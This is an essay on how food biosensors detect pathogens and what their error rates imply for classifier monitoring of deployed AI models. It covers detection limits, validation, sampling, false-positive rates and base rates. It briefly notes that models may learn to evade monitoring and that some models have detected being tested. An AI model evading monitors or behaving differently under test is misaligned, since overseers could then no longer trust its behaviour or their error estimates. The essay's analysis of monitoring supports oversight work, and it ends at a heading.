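# Biosensor-style monitoring of deployed AI systems: detection, false alarms and missed harms

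## What biosensors and AI output monitors do

A biosensor joins a biological recognition element, such as an antibody, to a component that turns binding into a measurable signal. Nath (2024), in *Advancements in food quality monitoring*, dates the first biosensor to 1956, when Leland Clark built an electrode for detecting oxygen, and the first commercial success, a glucose analyser, to 1975. Food scientists want biosensors mainly for speed. Assudani, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Biosensing technologies for foodborne pathogen detection and healthcare*, report that a bacterial culture usually takes two to five days, and they look forward to connected sensors that would raise alerts in real time throughout the food chain.

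Companies that run large AI models use automated detectors to scan prompts and outputs, because some users ask for help with malware, weapons or the sexual exploitation of children, and some of the models' answers would do harm if released. Like biosensors, these detectors search a large and mostly harmless stream for a small dangerous part. Food testing has a long record, its detectors have measured error rates, and people trust food that has passed its tests. Whether they can trust a monitored AI system on similar grounds depends on how each kind of detector works.

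### An antibody test for Salmonella

Thapa and Chen (2025), in *Quantitative Detection of Salmonella Typhimurium in Ground Chicken*, built a sensor for the second most common type of *Salmonella* in food-borne outbreaks. The sensor detects the bacterium with a monoclonal antibody, meaning that all copies are identical and bind the same target, in this case flagellin, the protein of the bacterium's swimming tail. The researchers fixed the antibody to one of two channels on a gold-coated chip and left the other without it.

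The transducer, the part that turns binding into a signal, is optical. Light reflects off the gold film, and the reflection depends on the refractive index of the thin layer of liquid touching the metal. When flagellin sticks to the antibodies, the index shifts, and the instrument records the shift using a technique called surface plasmon resonance. Chicken broth also changes the refractive index, even without *Salmonella*, so the researchers subtract the reading of the channel without antibodies from the reading of the channel with them.

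The chip's response weakens with each wash and reuse, so a raw reading would still be misleading. Thapa and Chen run a positive control, a sample known to contain *Salmonella*, in every cycle and express each result as a percentage of the control's response. They discard the chip once the control's response falls too low, which took more than 20 runs for most chips.

Then comes the threshold, the score above which a detector raises a flag. Clean chicken does not read exactly zero. Across 24 uncontaminated samples the average was 2.76% of the positive control, with a standard deviation of 1.93. Thapa and Chen add three standard deviations to the average:

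2.76 + 3 × 1.93 = 8.55

A reading above 8.55% counts as a detection. This threshold marks the test's detection limit, the smallest amount of a target that the test can reliably tell from none. Comparing the reading with the threshold is enough to trigger an alert, and the simplest display in Nath's catalogue of biosensor parts shows only whether the signal has crossed a threshold. After an alert, someone at the plant has to hold the batch, test it again or clean the equipment.

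In other biosensors, the recognition element can be a short synthetic strand of DNA or RNA, or a virus that infects only certain bacteria, and the transducer can measure electric current or tiny changes in mass. Assudani and colleagues report that most recent designs respond in 10 to 30 minutes. The optical reading of the chicken takes only 150 seconds, but the bacteria first have to multiply in warm broth for ten hours, since eight hours gave no detectable signal in preliminary trials. With preparation, the whole test takes about 14 hours. That is faster than the standard method, which takes at least 24 hours, but far from continuous monitoring of a production line.

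### Monitoring a deployed language model

The company running a language model can monitor it in several places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists hardware, user interactions, inputs and outputs, the model's internal computations, and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

A user sends a prompt and the model starts to generate a response. A detector reads the prompt, the response or both, and produces a score. If the score crosses the threshold, the system acts. The detector is usually a classifier, a second model that sorts text into allowed and flagged. Some classifiers assess the prompt and response together, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes both this design and a two-stage cascade that needs less compute. The score corresponds to the sensor's signal, and what the classifier has learned about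 harmful text corresponds to the antibody. The comparison is loose, because an antibody binds a molecule of a certain shape, while a classifier has to assess what a piece of writing means and what someone could do with it.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) gives a fairly full account of how the company monitors its Claude model and responds to misuse. Several classifiers, themselves versions of Claude, run at once, each checking for a particular kind of harm. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions to the model's prompt to redirect its answer. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the response altogether. Staff also look for patterns of violations and may warn a user or close the account. The system can also fall back to a less capable model instead of refusing a flagged request.

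When a system flags an exchange, it can interrupt the conversation, log the exchange, or queue it for a person to review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method from Anthropic in which the model gets a short extra instruction after each of its responses. It then returns a short assessment of whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether the model refused, and how urgently a human should look, with a one-sentence explanation. *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (Technopolis News, 2026) describes a narrower tool, an image classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) whose score guides human reviewers. OpenAI paired it with a more immediate response in ChatGPT, where users who try to obtain sexualised material about children see a warning and lose access to their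 account for 24 hours.

These uses differ in timing. Anthropic's May 2025 account of its ASL-3 safeguards lists real-time classifier guards separately from offline monitoring, which examines traffic afterwards. Offline analysis is slower but can cover more traffic at once. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, because some misuse, such as an automated influence campaign, looks suspicious only when many exchanges are viewed together. A sensor that tests one portion of chicken does no comparable analysis across samples.

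Monitoring takes place after a system is released. Before release, the developer or an outside group tests a model by giving it prepared tasks to learn what it can do and how it behaves. A report from the US standards agency NIST, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), counts a system as deployed once it is at least partly in operation, and describes monitoring as a necessary complement to earlier tests. Controlled tests cannot reproduce everything that users will try. A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, and some models have detected that they were being tested. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adds that a model may become more dangerous after release, for instance when people find new ways to connect it to outside tools.

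Testing AI systems before launch and monitoring them afterward inform each other. Anthropic's tests of a tool that lets Claude operate a computer indicated that it could help people generate and distribute spam, so the company built new methods for detecting spam before launching the tool.

The word "release" can confuse the comparison with food. A producer tests a batch before it leaves the plant and can hold it back. In AI monitoring, a single exchange corresponds to the batch, and the model is more like the factory. A real-time classifier can hold back an answer before the user sees it, even though the company released the model months earlier.

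### Four measures of a detector

Any detector that gives a yes or a no, for bacteria or for text, can go wrong in two ways. It can flag something harmless, which is a false positive or false alarm, or it can miss something harmful. Suppose that a detector screens 100 exchanges, of which 10 are truly harmful:

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
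| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Suppose a detector checks 100 exchanges, of which 10 are harmful (truly positive) and 90 are harmless (truly negative), and it flags 8 of the harmful ones and 9 of the harmless ones. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it leaves unflagged, here 81 of 90, or 90%, which makes the false-positive rate 10%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly positive, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here 8 of 17, or about 47%, so more than half of the flags are wrong. Predictive value depends on the base rate as well as on the detector, so it can change even if the detector stays the same.

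Machine-learning researchers call sensitivity "recall" and predictive value "precision". In the biosensor literature, "sensitivity" often has another meaning. Assudani and colleagues, for example, use it for the ability to detect low concentrations. A "highly sensitive" biosensor may therefore respond to very few bacteria, but readers still wouldn't know what share of contaminated samples it would flag in practice.

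Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on the model Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%. That is a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 99%, but calculating the predictive value also requires the base rate. According to Technopolis News, OpenAI's image classifier flagged 48% fewer images in early tests with partner companies while catching the same number of abusive ones, and a flagged image was twice as likely to be abusive. The second finding nearly follows from the first, because catching the same number of abusive images with about half as many flags nearly doubles the predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. If the detector in the table kept its 8 correct flags while its total flags fell from 17 to 9, its predictive value would rise from 47% to 89%.

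### The argument from precedent

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information check AI companies' safety and security claims. An appendix draws lessons from other industries, including food, with milk testing as the example. Farmers and dairy cooperatives test raw milk, processing plants test it again on arrival, and government inspectors take random samples along the supply chain. Each layer has its own methods and incentives, so one may catch contamination that another misses. Brundage and colleagues conclude that AI should also be tested at several stages and for several types of failure.

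That comparison is between food testing and audits of companies, not between biosensors and detectors that score outputs. Brundage and colleagues do not present the other industries as gold standards, and they point out that food safety rests on a century of well-understood science while the science of AI safety is still developing. Writers on misuse monitoring have mostly used other comparisons. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, compares it with cybersecurity, content moderation, fraud prevention and the screening of DNA orders, and O'Brien and colleagues take their incident-response framework from cybersecurity. The biosensor comparison is an inference someone could draw from the resemblance between two practices, rather than an established position with a literature of defenders and critics, and it needs at least five premises.

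1. The harm can be specified in advance. Thapa and Chen knew that they were looking for *Salmonella* and chose an antibody to match. AI developers can sometimes do something similar. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, whose staff wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and the company turned the list into a classifier.

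2. The detector can be calibrated against an accepted reference. The chicken samples contained known doses of bacteria, and the researchers also checked the sensor against an established counting method. Zhang and colleagues took the verdicts of a stronger classifier as their reference, so their 78% measures agreement with another detector, which may have errors of its own.

3. False alarms are few enough to check. A laboratory can retest a handful of suspect samples. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and even a small error rate on that volume could bury the reviewers.

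4. The target does not adapt to the detector. *Salmonella* does not rephrase itself after a failed attempt. O'Brien and colleagues warn that sophisticated attackers, and possibly the models themselves, may learn to evade monitoring.

5. An alert leads to action in time. For chicken, that means before the meat reaches a kitchen. For a dangerous answer from an AI system it may mean before the user reads it, which leaves seconds, although a campaign that runs for weeks gives investigators longer.

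The claim that monitoring catches some misuse needs few of these premises, and there is direct evidence for it. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. The food precedent suggests a stronger claim, that monitoring can provide a known level of protection, with error rates that a buyer or regulator can rely on. That claim needs all five premises. Without a trustworthy reference, a detector may work well, but nobody can say how well. Even a detector with excellent measured error rates does not protect anyone if nobody reads its alerts.

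## How small a contamination food tests can find

A food test offers a known level of protection only if its makers can state how little of the target it will find. That figure is the detection limit. IUPAC's *limit of detection*, an entry in the international chemistry union's dictionary of terms, derives it from blanks, which are samples that contain none of the target. The smallest signal that counts as a detection is

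threshold signal = mean of the blanks + k × standard deviation of the blanks

and the laboratory chooses k according to how confident it wants to be. Three is the most common choice, according to *The assessment of the usability of selected instrumental techniques*, and Thapa and Chen used it to get their 8.55%. If the blanks scatter in a bell curve, k = 3 lets about one clean sample in 740 cross the threshold. *Plasmonic Biosensors* describes a looser rule, k = 1.645, which lets one in 20 across.

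The threshold is a signal level, but the user of a test wants to know an amount. To convert one to the other, the laboratory also measures samples with known doses and draws a calibration curve through the results. Microbiologists count bacteria in colony-forming units (CFU). One CFU is a cell or clump of cells that can grow into a visible colony.

Suppose that a sensor's blanks average 2.0 units with a standard deviation of 0.5. The threshold is then 2.0 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. Suppose also that, above 10 CFU per millilitre, the signal follows the line

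signal = 0.5 + 1.5 × log₁₀(concentration)

The line reaches 3.5 where the logarithm is 2, so the detection limit is 100 CFU/mL. In a messier food, the blanks might still average 2.0 but scatter twice as much. Even with the same antibody and instrument, the threshold would rise to 5.0 and the detection limit would rise tenfold, to 1,000 CFU/mL.

This formula limits false alarms on clean samples but does much less to limit misses. According to LIMSWiki's *Detection limit*, a sample exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of reading below it. To reach 95% sensitivity, and so miss only 5% of samples, a sensor needs an average signal 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold. In the first example, that means a signal of about 4.3 and a concentration of about 350 CFU/mL, three and a half times the detection limit of 100.

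Researchers can also choose how to calculate the detection limit. Zolti (2023), in *A Portable Electrochemical Biosensor for Detection of Listeria Monocytogenes*, lists five methods, and the result also depends on the choice of blank. *Monitoring Vaccine-Induced Antibody Levels Using Carbon Nanotube-Based Field-Effect Transistors* gives a limit of 4.82 femtograms per millilitre for one antibody when the weakest antibody solution is the blank. The limit for the same antibody is more than 200 times lower when the blank is plain buffer. *Towards a Uniform Metrological Assessment of Grating-Based Optical Fiber Sensors* notes that published limits are quite often below the lowest concentration tested, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

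Bacteria come in whole cells, so a small sample of contaminated food can contain none, which is mostly not a problem with dissolved chemicals. Zolti's portable *Listeria* sensor has a stated detection limit of 10 CFU/mL in dilute chicken broth and tests a 0.1 mL drop. At that concentration, a drop contains one bacterium on average, but about 37% of drops contain none by chance, and no sensor can detect the contamination from those drops.

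### Culture, immunoassay, PCR and biosensors compared

Food laboratories mostly use three established kinds of test. In culture, technicians grow the bacteria on nutrient plates until they can see and identify the colonies, and regulators still treat this as the reference method. Immunoassays use antibodies, and in the most common form, ELISA, an enzyme attached to the antibody produces a colour. PCR, the polymerase chain reaction, copies a chosen stretch of the pathogen's DNA until there is enough to measure.

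Legan, Post and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Microbiological Method Equivalence*, compiled the ELISA and PCR figures in the table below. The culture times combine the two to five days that Assudani and colleagues report with the five to seven days in Gumush, Al-Attar and colleagues (2026), *Advanced biosensing strategies for high-risk foodborne pathogens*. The biosensor figures also come from Assudani and colleagues.

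| Method | Detection limit | Usual time to a result |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | About 1 CFU in a whole portion, because growth is part of the method | 2 to 7 days |
| ELISA | 100 to 100,000 CFU/mL | 2 days |
| PCR | 100 to 100,000 CFU/mL | 1 to 2 days |
| Biosensor | Often below 10 CFU/mL | Mostly under 30 minutes, without preparation |

Individual biosensors vary far more than the last row suggests. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Biosensors for Enhanced Detection of Foodborne Pathogens* (Banicod, Tabassum and colleagues, 2025) cites one that detected *Vibrio* in seafood at about 6 CFU/mL in under half an hour, and another that needed 500 CFU/mL to detect *E. coli* in juice. Gumush and colleagues describe a strip test for *Salmonella* with a visual detection limit of 1,000 CFU/mL.

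By these figures, a good biosensor is faster than PCR and has a lower detection limit. But regulations require tests to detect 1 to 3 CFU in 25 to 375 grams of food, according to Jie Xu of the Georgia Tech Research Institute, writing in Food Safety Magazine. A laboratory typically mixes 25 grams of food with 225 millilitres of liquid, so one bacterium in the mixture is a concentration of 0.004 CFU/mL. A PCR limit of 1,000 CFU/mL is 250,000 times too high to detect that, and a biosensor limit of 10 CFU/mL is still 2,500 times too high.

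### Enrichment

Laboratories close this gap by growing the bacteria before testing. This step, called enrichment, keeps the portion in warm nutrient broth for several hours or overnight. A single cell has to become 250,000 before the mixture reaches 1,000 CFU/mL, which takes 18 doublings. If the bacteria divide every 20 minutes without a pause, that takes six hours.

A biosensor with a limit of 10 CFU/mL needs only 12 doublings, or four hours, so a detector that is a hundred times more sensitive saves about two hours of growth. In practice both figures are too optimistic, because cold, heat or drying may have injured the cells, which then need time to recover before they divide. Thapa and Chen's chicken samples needed ten hours.

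Legan and colleagues describe the same trade-off among commercial kits. Makers shorten the enrichment when a kit's detection step is more sensitive and lengthen it when the step is less sensitive, so the full procedures are about equally able to find a pathogen. A laboratory that compares two kits by the detection limits of their final steps would learn little about which one misses more contaminated food.

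Enrichment also weakens the claim that biosensors detect pathogens in real time. The sensor may respond within minutes, but to a sample taken from the line many hours earlier, so the result comes too late to stop the line as contaminated meat goes past. A faster result still helps a producer holding a batch in cold storage, because each hour saved reduces storage costs and leaves more shelf life.

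Developers could skip enrichment and concentrate the bacteria with filters or magnetic particles. They would then lose a second benefit of growth, which is that only living cells multiply. PCR can detect DNA from bacteria that cooking has already killed, which gives the producer a false alarm. Gumush and colleagues note the same weakness in sensors based on CRISPR, a gene-cutting system that recognises DNA sequences.

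### From clean buffer to real food

Substances in food can interfere with a test, which is called a matrix effect. Lee and You (2025), in *An Integrated System Combining Filter-Assisted Sample Preparation and Colorimetric Biosensing*, measured this interference by running the same sensor in a clean salt solution and in a range of foods.

Lee and You's sensor uses red particles of gold, 13 nanometres across, and antibodies that can link them together. At the right concentration of antibody, the particles clump and the red fades. Bacteria bind some of the antibody, so a contaminated sample needs more of it before the colour changes. They test each sample at several antibody concentrations and compare it with a control that contains no bacteria. In salt solution, 10 CFU/mL of *E. coli*, *Salmonella* or *Listeria* was enough to shift the result.

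The researchers then tried beef, cucumber and melon. When they blended the food, mashed it in liquid or passed it through a coarse filter, even the uncontaminated controls tended to shift as if they contained bacteria. Proteins and fats stick to the gold particles, and acidity and salt make the particles clump even without bacteria. In blended beef they clumped so heavily that the sensor was unreadable.

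Lee and You solved most of this with a second, finer filter. The coarse filter catches food debris and the fine one catches bacteria, which they rinse off into two millilitres of clean liquid. This takes less than three minutes, and the controls then behaved almost as they did in the salt solution. However, the filters also lose bacteria. Of 1,000 CFU added to 25 grams of food, they recovered roughly 160 to 210 from vegetables and only 30 to 55 from meat. Protein from egg shells blocked the filter completely.

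The published detection limit is 10 CFU/mL in both the salt solution and food, but the food figure refers to the filtered liquid. To reach that concentration, Lee and You needed about 100 CFU in 25 grams of vegetables, or 1,000 CFU in 25 grams of meat, melon or cheese brine. Assudani and colleagues report that 10 to 100 CFU of *E. coli* O157:H7 can make a person ill, so a portion of lettuce could pass this test and still cause an infection. Skipping enrichment cut the test to about three hours, including the time for the antibodies to bind, but the test is still far from the one-cell standard.

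Other tests are also less sensitive in food. Lee and You cite a strip test for *Salmonella* whose detection limit rose from 8.6 CFU/mL in pure culture to 410 CFU/mL in milk, and a PCR method whose limits were about ten times higher in meat. A result reported "in food" can also involve very little food. Zolti's portable sensor had a detection limit of 10 CFU/mL in chicken broth and 55 CFU/mL in buffer, but the broth was 99% buffer.

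Other bacteria can also interfere. An antibody may bind a harmless relative of the target, which is called cross-reactivity. Gumush and colleagues explain that polyclonal antibodies, a mixture that binds several sites on the target, are cheaper than monoclonal ones but more prone to this error. Bacteria can also stick to the sensor without any antibody. Zolti's *Listeria* sensor captures its target with a virus that infects *Listeria*. Without the virus, the bare electrode responded more to *Salmonella* and *E. coli* than to *Listeria*. With the virus, the sensor responded far more to *Listeria* than to the other two, though it still responded slightly to them.

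### How a test earns its certificate

A detection limit in a research paper is the developer's own result. Before a regulator or a large buyer accepts a test, its developer usually has to validate it by showing, through a set procedure, that it performs as well as a reference method. The two main procedures are those of AOAC INTERNATIONAL, a standards association for analytical methods, and ISO 16140-2, from the International Organization for Standardization. iTeh Standards' *ISO 16140-2:2016* outlines two phases, in which the organising laboratory compares the new method with the reference and then several laboratories repeat the comparison.

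The US Food and Drug Administration's validation guidelines for microbial pathogens (FDA, 2019) set similar requirements, with specific numbers. The developer starts with pure cultures. The test must recognise at least 50 strains of the target, or 100 types if the target is *Salmonella*, because an antibody that works on one strain may miss others. The developer also tests 30 strains of other bacteria, mainly close relatives that might cross-react. *STWG Objective #11* (2006) already describes panels of 50 target and 30 non-target strains as AOAC practice.

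In the next stage, the developer tests five clean portions of each food, 20 portions with very few bacteria and five with about ten times as many. The developer first stores the contaminated portions for two or three days if the food is refrigerated, or for at least two weeks if it is frozen or keeps at room temperature, so that the bacteria are as stressed as they would be in a shop. In one food, competing bacteria outnumber the target bacteria by ten to one. For full validation, ten outside laboratories must then produce usable results.

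Validators score a method by its probability of detection, the share of portions at a given contamination level that test positive. At the low level, this share must be between 25% and 75% so that validators can tell better methods from worse ones. If every portion contained thousands of bacteria, good and mediocre methods would both score 100%.

Legan and colleagues put the low level at about 1 CFU per portion or less. At an average of one, chance leaves 37% of portions with no bacteria, so a perfect method would detect bacteria in 63%. The LOD50 is the average contamination level at which a method detects bacteria in half the portions, which for a perfect method is 0.69 CFU per portion. ISO compares two methods by the ratio of their LOD50s. If a new method's LOD50 is 1.4 CFU per portion and the reference method's is 0.7, the ratio is 2. Unlike a limit calculated from blanks, the LOD50 reflects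 the whole procedure, including enrichment, interference from the food and the chance that a portion contains no cells.

A new method that is declared "equivalent" to the reference may still be much worse at finding contamination. According to Legan and colleagues, a new method qualifies if its detection limit is not statistically different from that of the reference. Suppose the reference finds contamination in 13 of 20 portions and the new method finds it in 11. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 30, so these data can't rule out that the new method is 40 points worse. Food Quality & Safety reports that the statistical test in the 2003 version of the ISO standard could not in practice detect differences that many microbiologists considered important, and that the later version instead sets maximum numbers of disagreements between the two methods.

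Validation also has a limited scope. For regulatory use, the FDA accepts a method only for foods in which someone has tested it. AOAC is less strict. *Microbiological Detection Methods Assuring the Right Fit* (2019) reports that AOAC divides food into more than 100 subcategories but requires tests on only 15 foods for its broadest certificate. Extending the results to other foods depends on judgements about which foods resemble each other. Even so, the certificate specifies an organism, a set of foods and a portion size. A comparable figure for an AI classifier would have to specify the kind of harm, the languages and the kind of traffic for which it holds.

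### The food that nobody tests

Even a perfect test can find bacteria only in the portions that reach the laboratory. Testing destroys the food, so most of a batch never gets there. If a share p of the units in a large batch is contaminated and a producer tests n of them at random, the chance of including at least one contaminated unit is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one unit in 1,000 is contaminated, a sample of 60 has about a 6% chance (1 − 0.999⁶⁰) of including at least one contaminated unit, so the producer would miss the contamination about 94% of the time.

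| Contaminated units | Chance that 60 tested units include one | Units needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 95% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 2,995 |

Sixty clean results are good evidence that fewer than one unit in 20 is contaminated, but they do almost nothing to rule out a rate of one in 1,000, which would mean 100 contaminated packets in a batch of 100,000.

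Laboratories can run fewer tests by pooling portions. The FDA guidelines describe a 375-gram composite made from fifteen 25-gram portions, which test developers validate by mixing one contaminated portion with fourteen clean ones. Pooling reduces 60 portions to four tests and 2,995 portions to 200, though the producer still has to give up 75 kilograms of food for the larger sample.

The table also assumes that the test never misses and that contamination is spread at random. If the test finds only 80% of contaminated units, a producer must test 3,744 units instead of 2,995 for a 95% chance of finding one. Clustering can be a bigger problem. Banicod and colleagues list the uneven distribution of pathogens within food among the main difficulties of detection, and a producer who takes all the samples from one pallet may miss bacteria concentrated in another. A clean result therefore cannot replace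 cooking, chilling and hygiene, which protect untested units.

An AI company can have a classifier score every exchange, instead of 60 in a batch, because reading an exchange doesn't use it up the way testing food does. Sampling is a problem only where the company relies on people to review exchanges, or on a model too expensive to run on all of them.

### Are biosensors in commercial use?

A sensor that continuously monitored everything on a production line would solve much of the sampling problem for food too, but continuous in-line biosensors for pathogens are still prototypes, and there is no good evidence of routine commercial use.

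Four reviews by researchers in the field, who have little reason to play down the technology's success, suggest that food biosensors are still little used outside the laboratory. Singh and Sharanagat (2023), in *Application of biosensors against food-borne pathogens*, found that companies had launched very few products. Xu, in Food Safety Magazine, describes the use of biosensors outside research laboratories as limited. Tsegay, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Biosensing Strategies to Monitor Contaminants and Additives on Fish, Meat, Poultry*, write that biosensors for meat and fish are not yet fully part of producers' systems for managing hazards, and they blame gaps in standardisation and validation. Gumush and colleagues (May 2026) describe a persistent gap between the laboratory and real-world use, and say that users must first isolate the bacteria from the food or enrich them. None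 of the reviews includes a count of installations, so a few plants may be running pilots.

Tsegay and colleagues report that smart packaging is increasingly common, including labels that record whether a product has been too warm or that react to spoilage. These labels can warn of conditions in which bacteria grow, but they do not identify *Salmonella* or *Listeria*. To identify these bacteria, producers send samples for culture or use validated kits, mostly PCR and immunoassays, after enrichment. According to market reports cited by Zolti, food is the fastest-growing field for biosensors. This indicates commercial interest but doesn't show that anyone has put a pathogen sensor on a production line.

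Zolti's experiments suggest how far the portable *Listeria* sensor is from in-line use. It also worked with liquid flowing past it, as an in-line device must, but at rates such as half a millilitre per minute. At that rate, a litre would take 33 hours. The sensor also ages, and an earlier version lost 70% of its signal after two weeks in storage.

Food safety has no track record of continuous monitoring for AI companies to learn from. The companies are ahead here, since their classifiers already screen live traffic. Food safety can offer long experience with validated tests on samples. The laboratories that run these tests know which organism they are looking for and can often wait a day or more for the result.

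## Why rare targets produce mostly false alarms

A company that scores every exchange has no sampling problem, but it runs its detector millions of times a day, nearly always on harmless exchanges. Even a tiny false-positive rate can then produce far more false flags than there are harmful exchanges.

### Bayes' rule

A reviewer looking at a flagged exchange wants to know how likely it is to be harmful, which is called the predictive value. Developers instead measure how often the detector flags exchanges they already know to be harmful, and how often it flags ones they know to be harmless. Bayes' rule relates these two rates to the predictive value.

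Let H mean that an exchange is harmful and F that the detector flags it. P(F | H), the probability of a flag given that the exchange is harmful, is the sensitivity, and P(H | F) is the predictive value. The probability that an exchange is both harmful and flagged is P(H) × P(F | H). It is also P(F) × P(H | F), because the order of the two conditions makes no difference. Setting these equal and dividing by P(F) gives

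P(H | F) = P(H) × P(F | H) / P(F)

Some flags fall on harmful exchanges and the rest on harmless ones, so P(F) is the sum of two parts:

predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

For the earlier example of 100 exchanges, the formula gives (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 47%, the same result as counting the flags.

The rule is often easier to use with odds:

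odds after a flag = odds before × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

In the same example, the odds of harm start at 1 to 9. The ratio of the sensitivity to the false-positive rate is 80% / 10% = 8, so a flag raises the odds to 8 to 9. The table shows how the predictive value falls as the base rate falls, for a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

| Base rate | Predictive value |
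|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.18% |

People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge a test, which is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), illustrates it with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

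Violations are also rare in food testing. Kizililsoley, van Meer and colleagues (2025), in *Food safety trends across Europe*, combined 392 million official test results for pesticides, veterinary drugs and other chemicals, and found 97,254 that broke the rules, or about one in 4,000. At that base rate, about 31% of the alarms from the detector in the table would be correct. One in 4,000 is only a rough guide to the true base rate, because nobody had evaluated about a quarter of the results against a limit, and inspectors chose some of the samples because they looked risky. The rate also depends on whether it is measured per test or per sample. Laboratories run many tests on one sample, so the 97,254 results could come from as many as 0.64% of the samples.

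### Ten million exchanges a day

Suppose an AI company handles 10 million exchanges a day, one in a million is harmful, and the company uses the detector in the table. These numbers are invented, but readers can easily substitute their own.

The detector flags 9 of the day's 10 harmful exchanges and misses 1. It also wrongly flags 0.05% of the 9,999,990 harmless exchanges, or about 5,000. Of the day's 5,009 flags, therefore, only 9 are correct, or about one in 557.

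A more sensitive detector that caught all 10 harmful exchanges would raise the predictive value only from 0.18% to 0.20%, while halving the false-positive rate would double it. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could raise only about 9 false flags a day, a false-positive rate of about one in 1.1 million.

To show that a detector's false-positive rate is below one in 1.1 million, a developer would need to run it on about 3.3 million exchanges known to be harmless and get no false flags. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 3/n has about a 5% chance of getting through n harmless cases without an error, so an error-free run of n cases supports, with 95% confidence, a rate below 3/n.

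The false flags also make it hard to learn the base rate. Their daily total would vary by about 70 in either direction by chance alone, so someone watching only the number of flags could hardly tell a day with no harmful exchanges from a day with 50.

The company could truthfully report that 99.99999% of unflagged exchanges were harmless, but that figure is high mostly because harm is rare. With the detector switched off, 99.9999% of all exchanges would still be harmless.

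### A second test

The company could run a second, more careful test on the 5,009 flagged exchanges, as in the two-stage cascade described earlier. Suppose this test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. It would keep 95% of the 9 true flags, or about 8.6, and 1% of the 5,000 false ones, or 50. About one in seven of the remaining flags would be correct, compared with one in 557 before. The two tests together would catch 85.5% of harmful exchanges, slightly fewer than the 90% caught by the first test alone.

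This calculation assumes that the second test is as accurate on the first test's mistakes as on ordinary traffic, which is often untrue. If the first classifier flags a chemistry student's homework because it resembles a request for help with a poison, a second classifier trained on similar examples may well make the same mistake. Suppose the second test always repeats some of the 5,000 false flags and clears 99% of the others.

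| Share of false flags that always fool the second test | False flags left | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 15% |
| 5% | about 300 | 2.8% |
| 20% | 1,040 | 0.8% |
| All | 5,000 | 0.17% |

Even in the last row, the second test could have a measured specificity of 99%. A test that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary traffic would flag 100,000 of the day's 10 million exchanges, and those could include all 5,000 of the first test's mistakes. The useful figure is the second test's specificity on exchanges that the first test has wrongly flagged, which developers have to measure separately.

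### Repeated testing

A conversation usually has more than one exchange, and each one gives the detector another chance to make a mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless session of 20 exchanges is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰ = 0.00995

or about 1%, twenty times the rate for a single exchange. Someone who had one such session every day for a year would have about a 97% chance of at least one false flag.

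Repetition within sessions changes how false flags are spread, but not their total number. Ten million exchanges make 500,000 sessions of 20, and if errors are independent, the 5,000 false flags fall on nearly 5,000 different sessions. At the other extreme, a detector might flag every exchange about a harmless topic, so that the same 5,000 flags fall on 250 sessions, all belonging to a few nurses or crime novelists. Real traffic probably lies in between.

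Harmful sessions also give the detector more chances to catch harm. A detector that catches only half of harmful exchanges would catch at least one in a series of five about 97% of the time, again if its errors are independent. But a user who has found wording that gets past the detector can keep using it, and the detector is then only slightly more likely to catch harm in five exchanges than in one.

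### False alarms per day, time between alarms and delay

The same detector can have a false-positive rate of 0.05% or 1%, depending on whether its developer counts exchanges or sessions. For a monitor that never stops, it's more useful to count false alarms over time:

false alarms per day = harmless cases tested per day × false-positive rate

The average time between false alarms is the inverse of their frequency. In the worked example, 5,000 a day is one every 17 seconds. An air sensor with the same 0.05% false-alarm rate that runs one test an hour would give a false alarm about every 83 days, but a network of 1,000 such sensors would give one every two hours.

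The third measure is the delay before detection, the time from the hazard's arrival to the alert. Designers can usually reduce false alarms by accepting a longer delay. If the hourly sensor raised an alarm only after two positive tests in a row, and its errors were independent, the average time between false alarms would grow from 83 days to more than 450 years. However, the alarm would come an hour later, and with 90% sensitivity, both tests would detect a real hazard only 81% of the time. The 450-year figure is also an overestimate, because whatever caused the first false positive, such as dust or harmless bacteria on the wind, is often still present an hour later.

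### Axelsson's argument about computer intrusion

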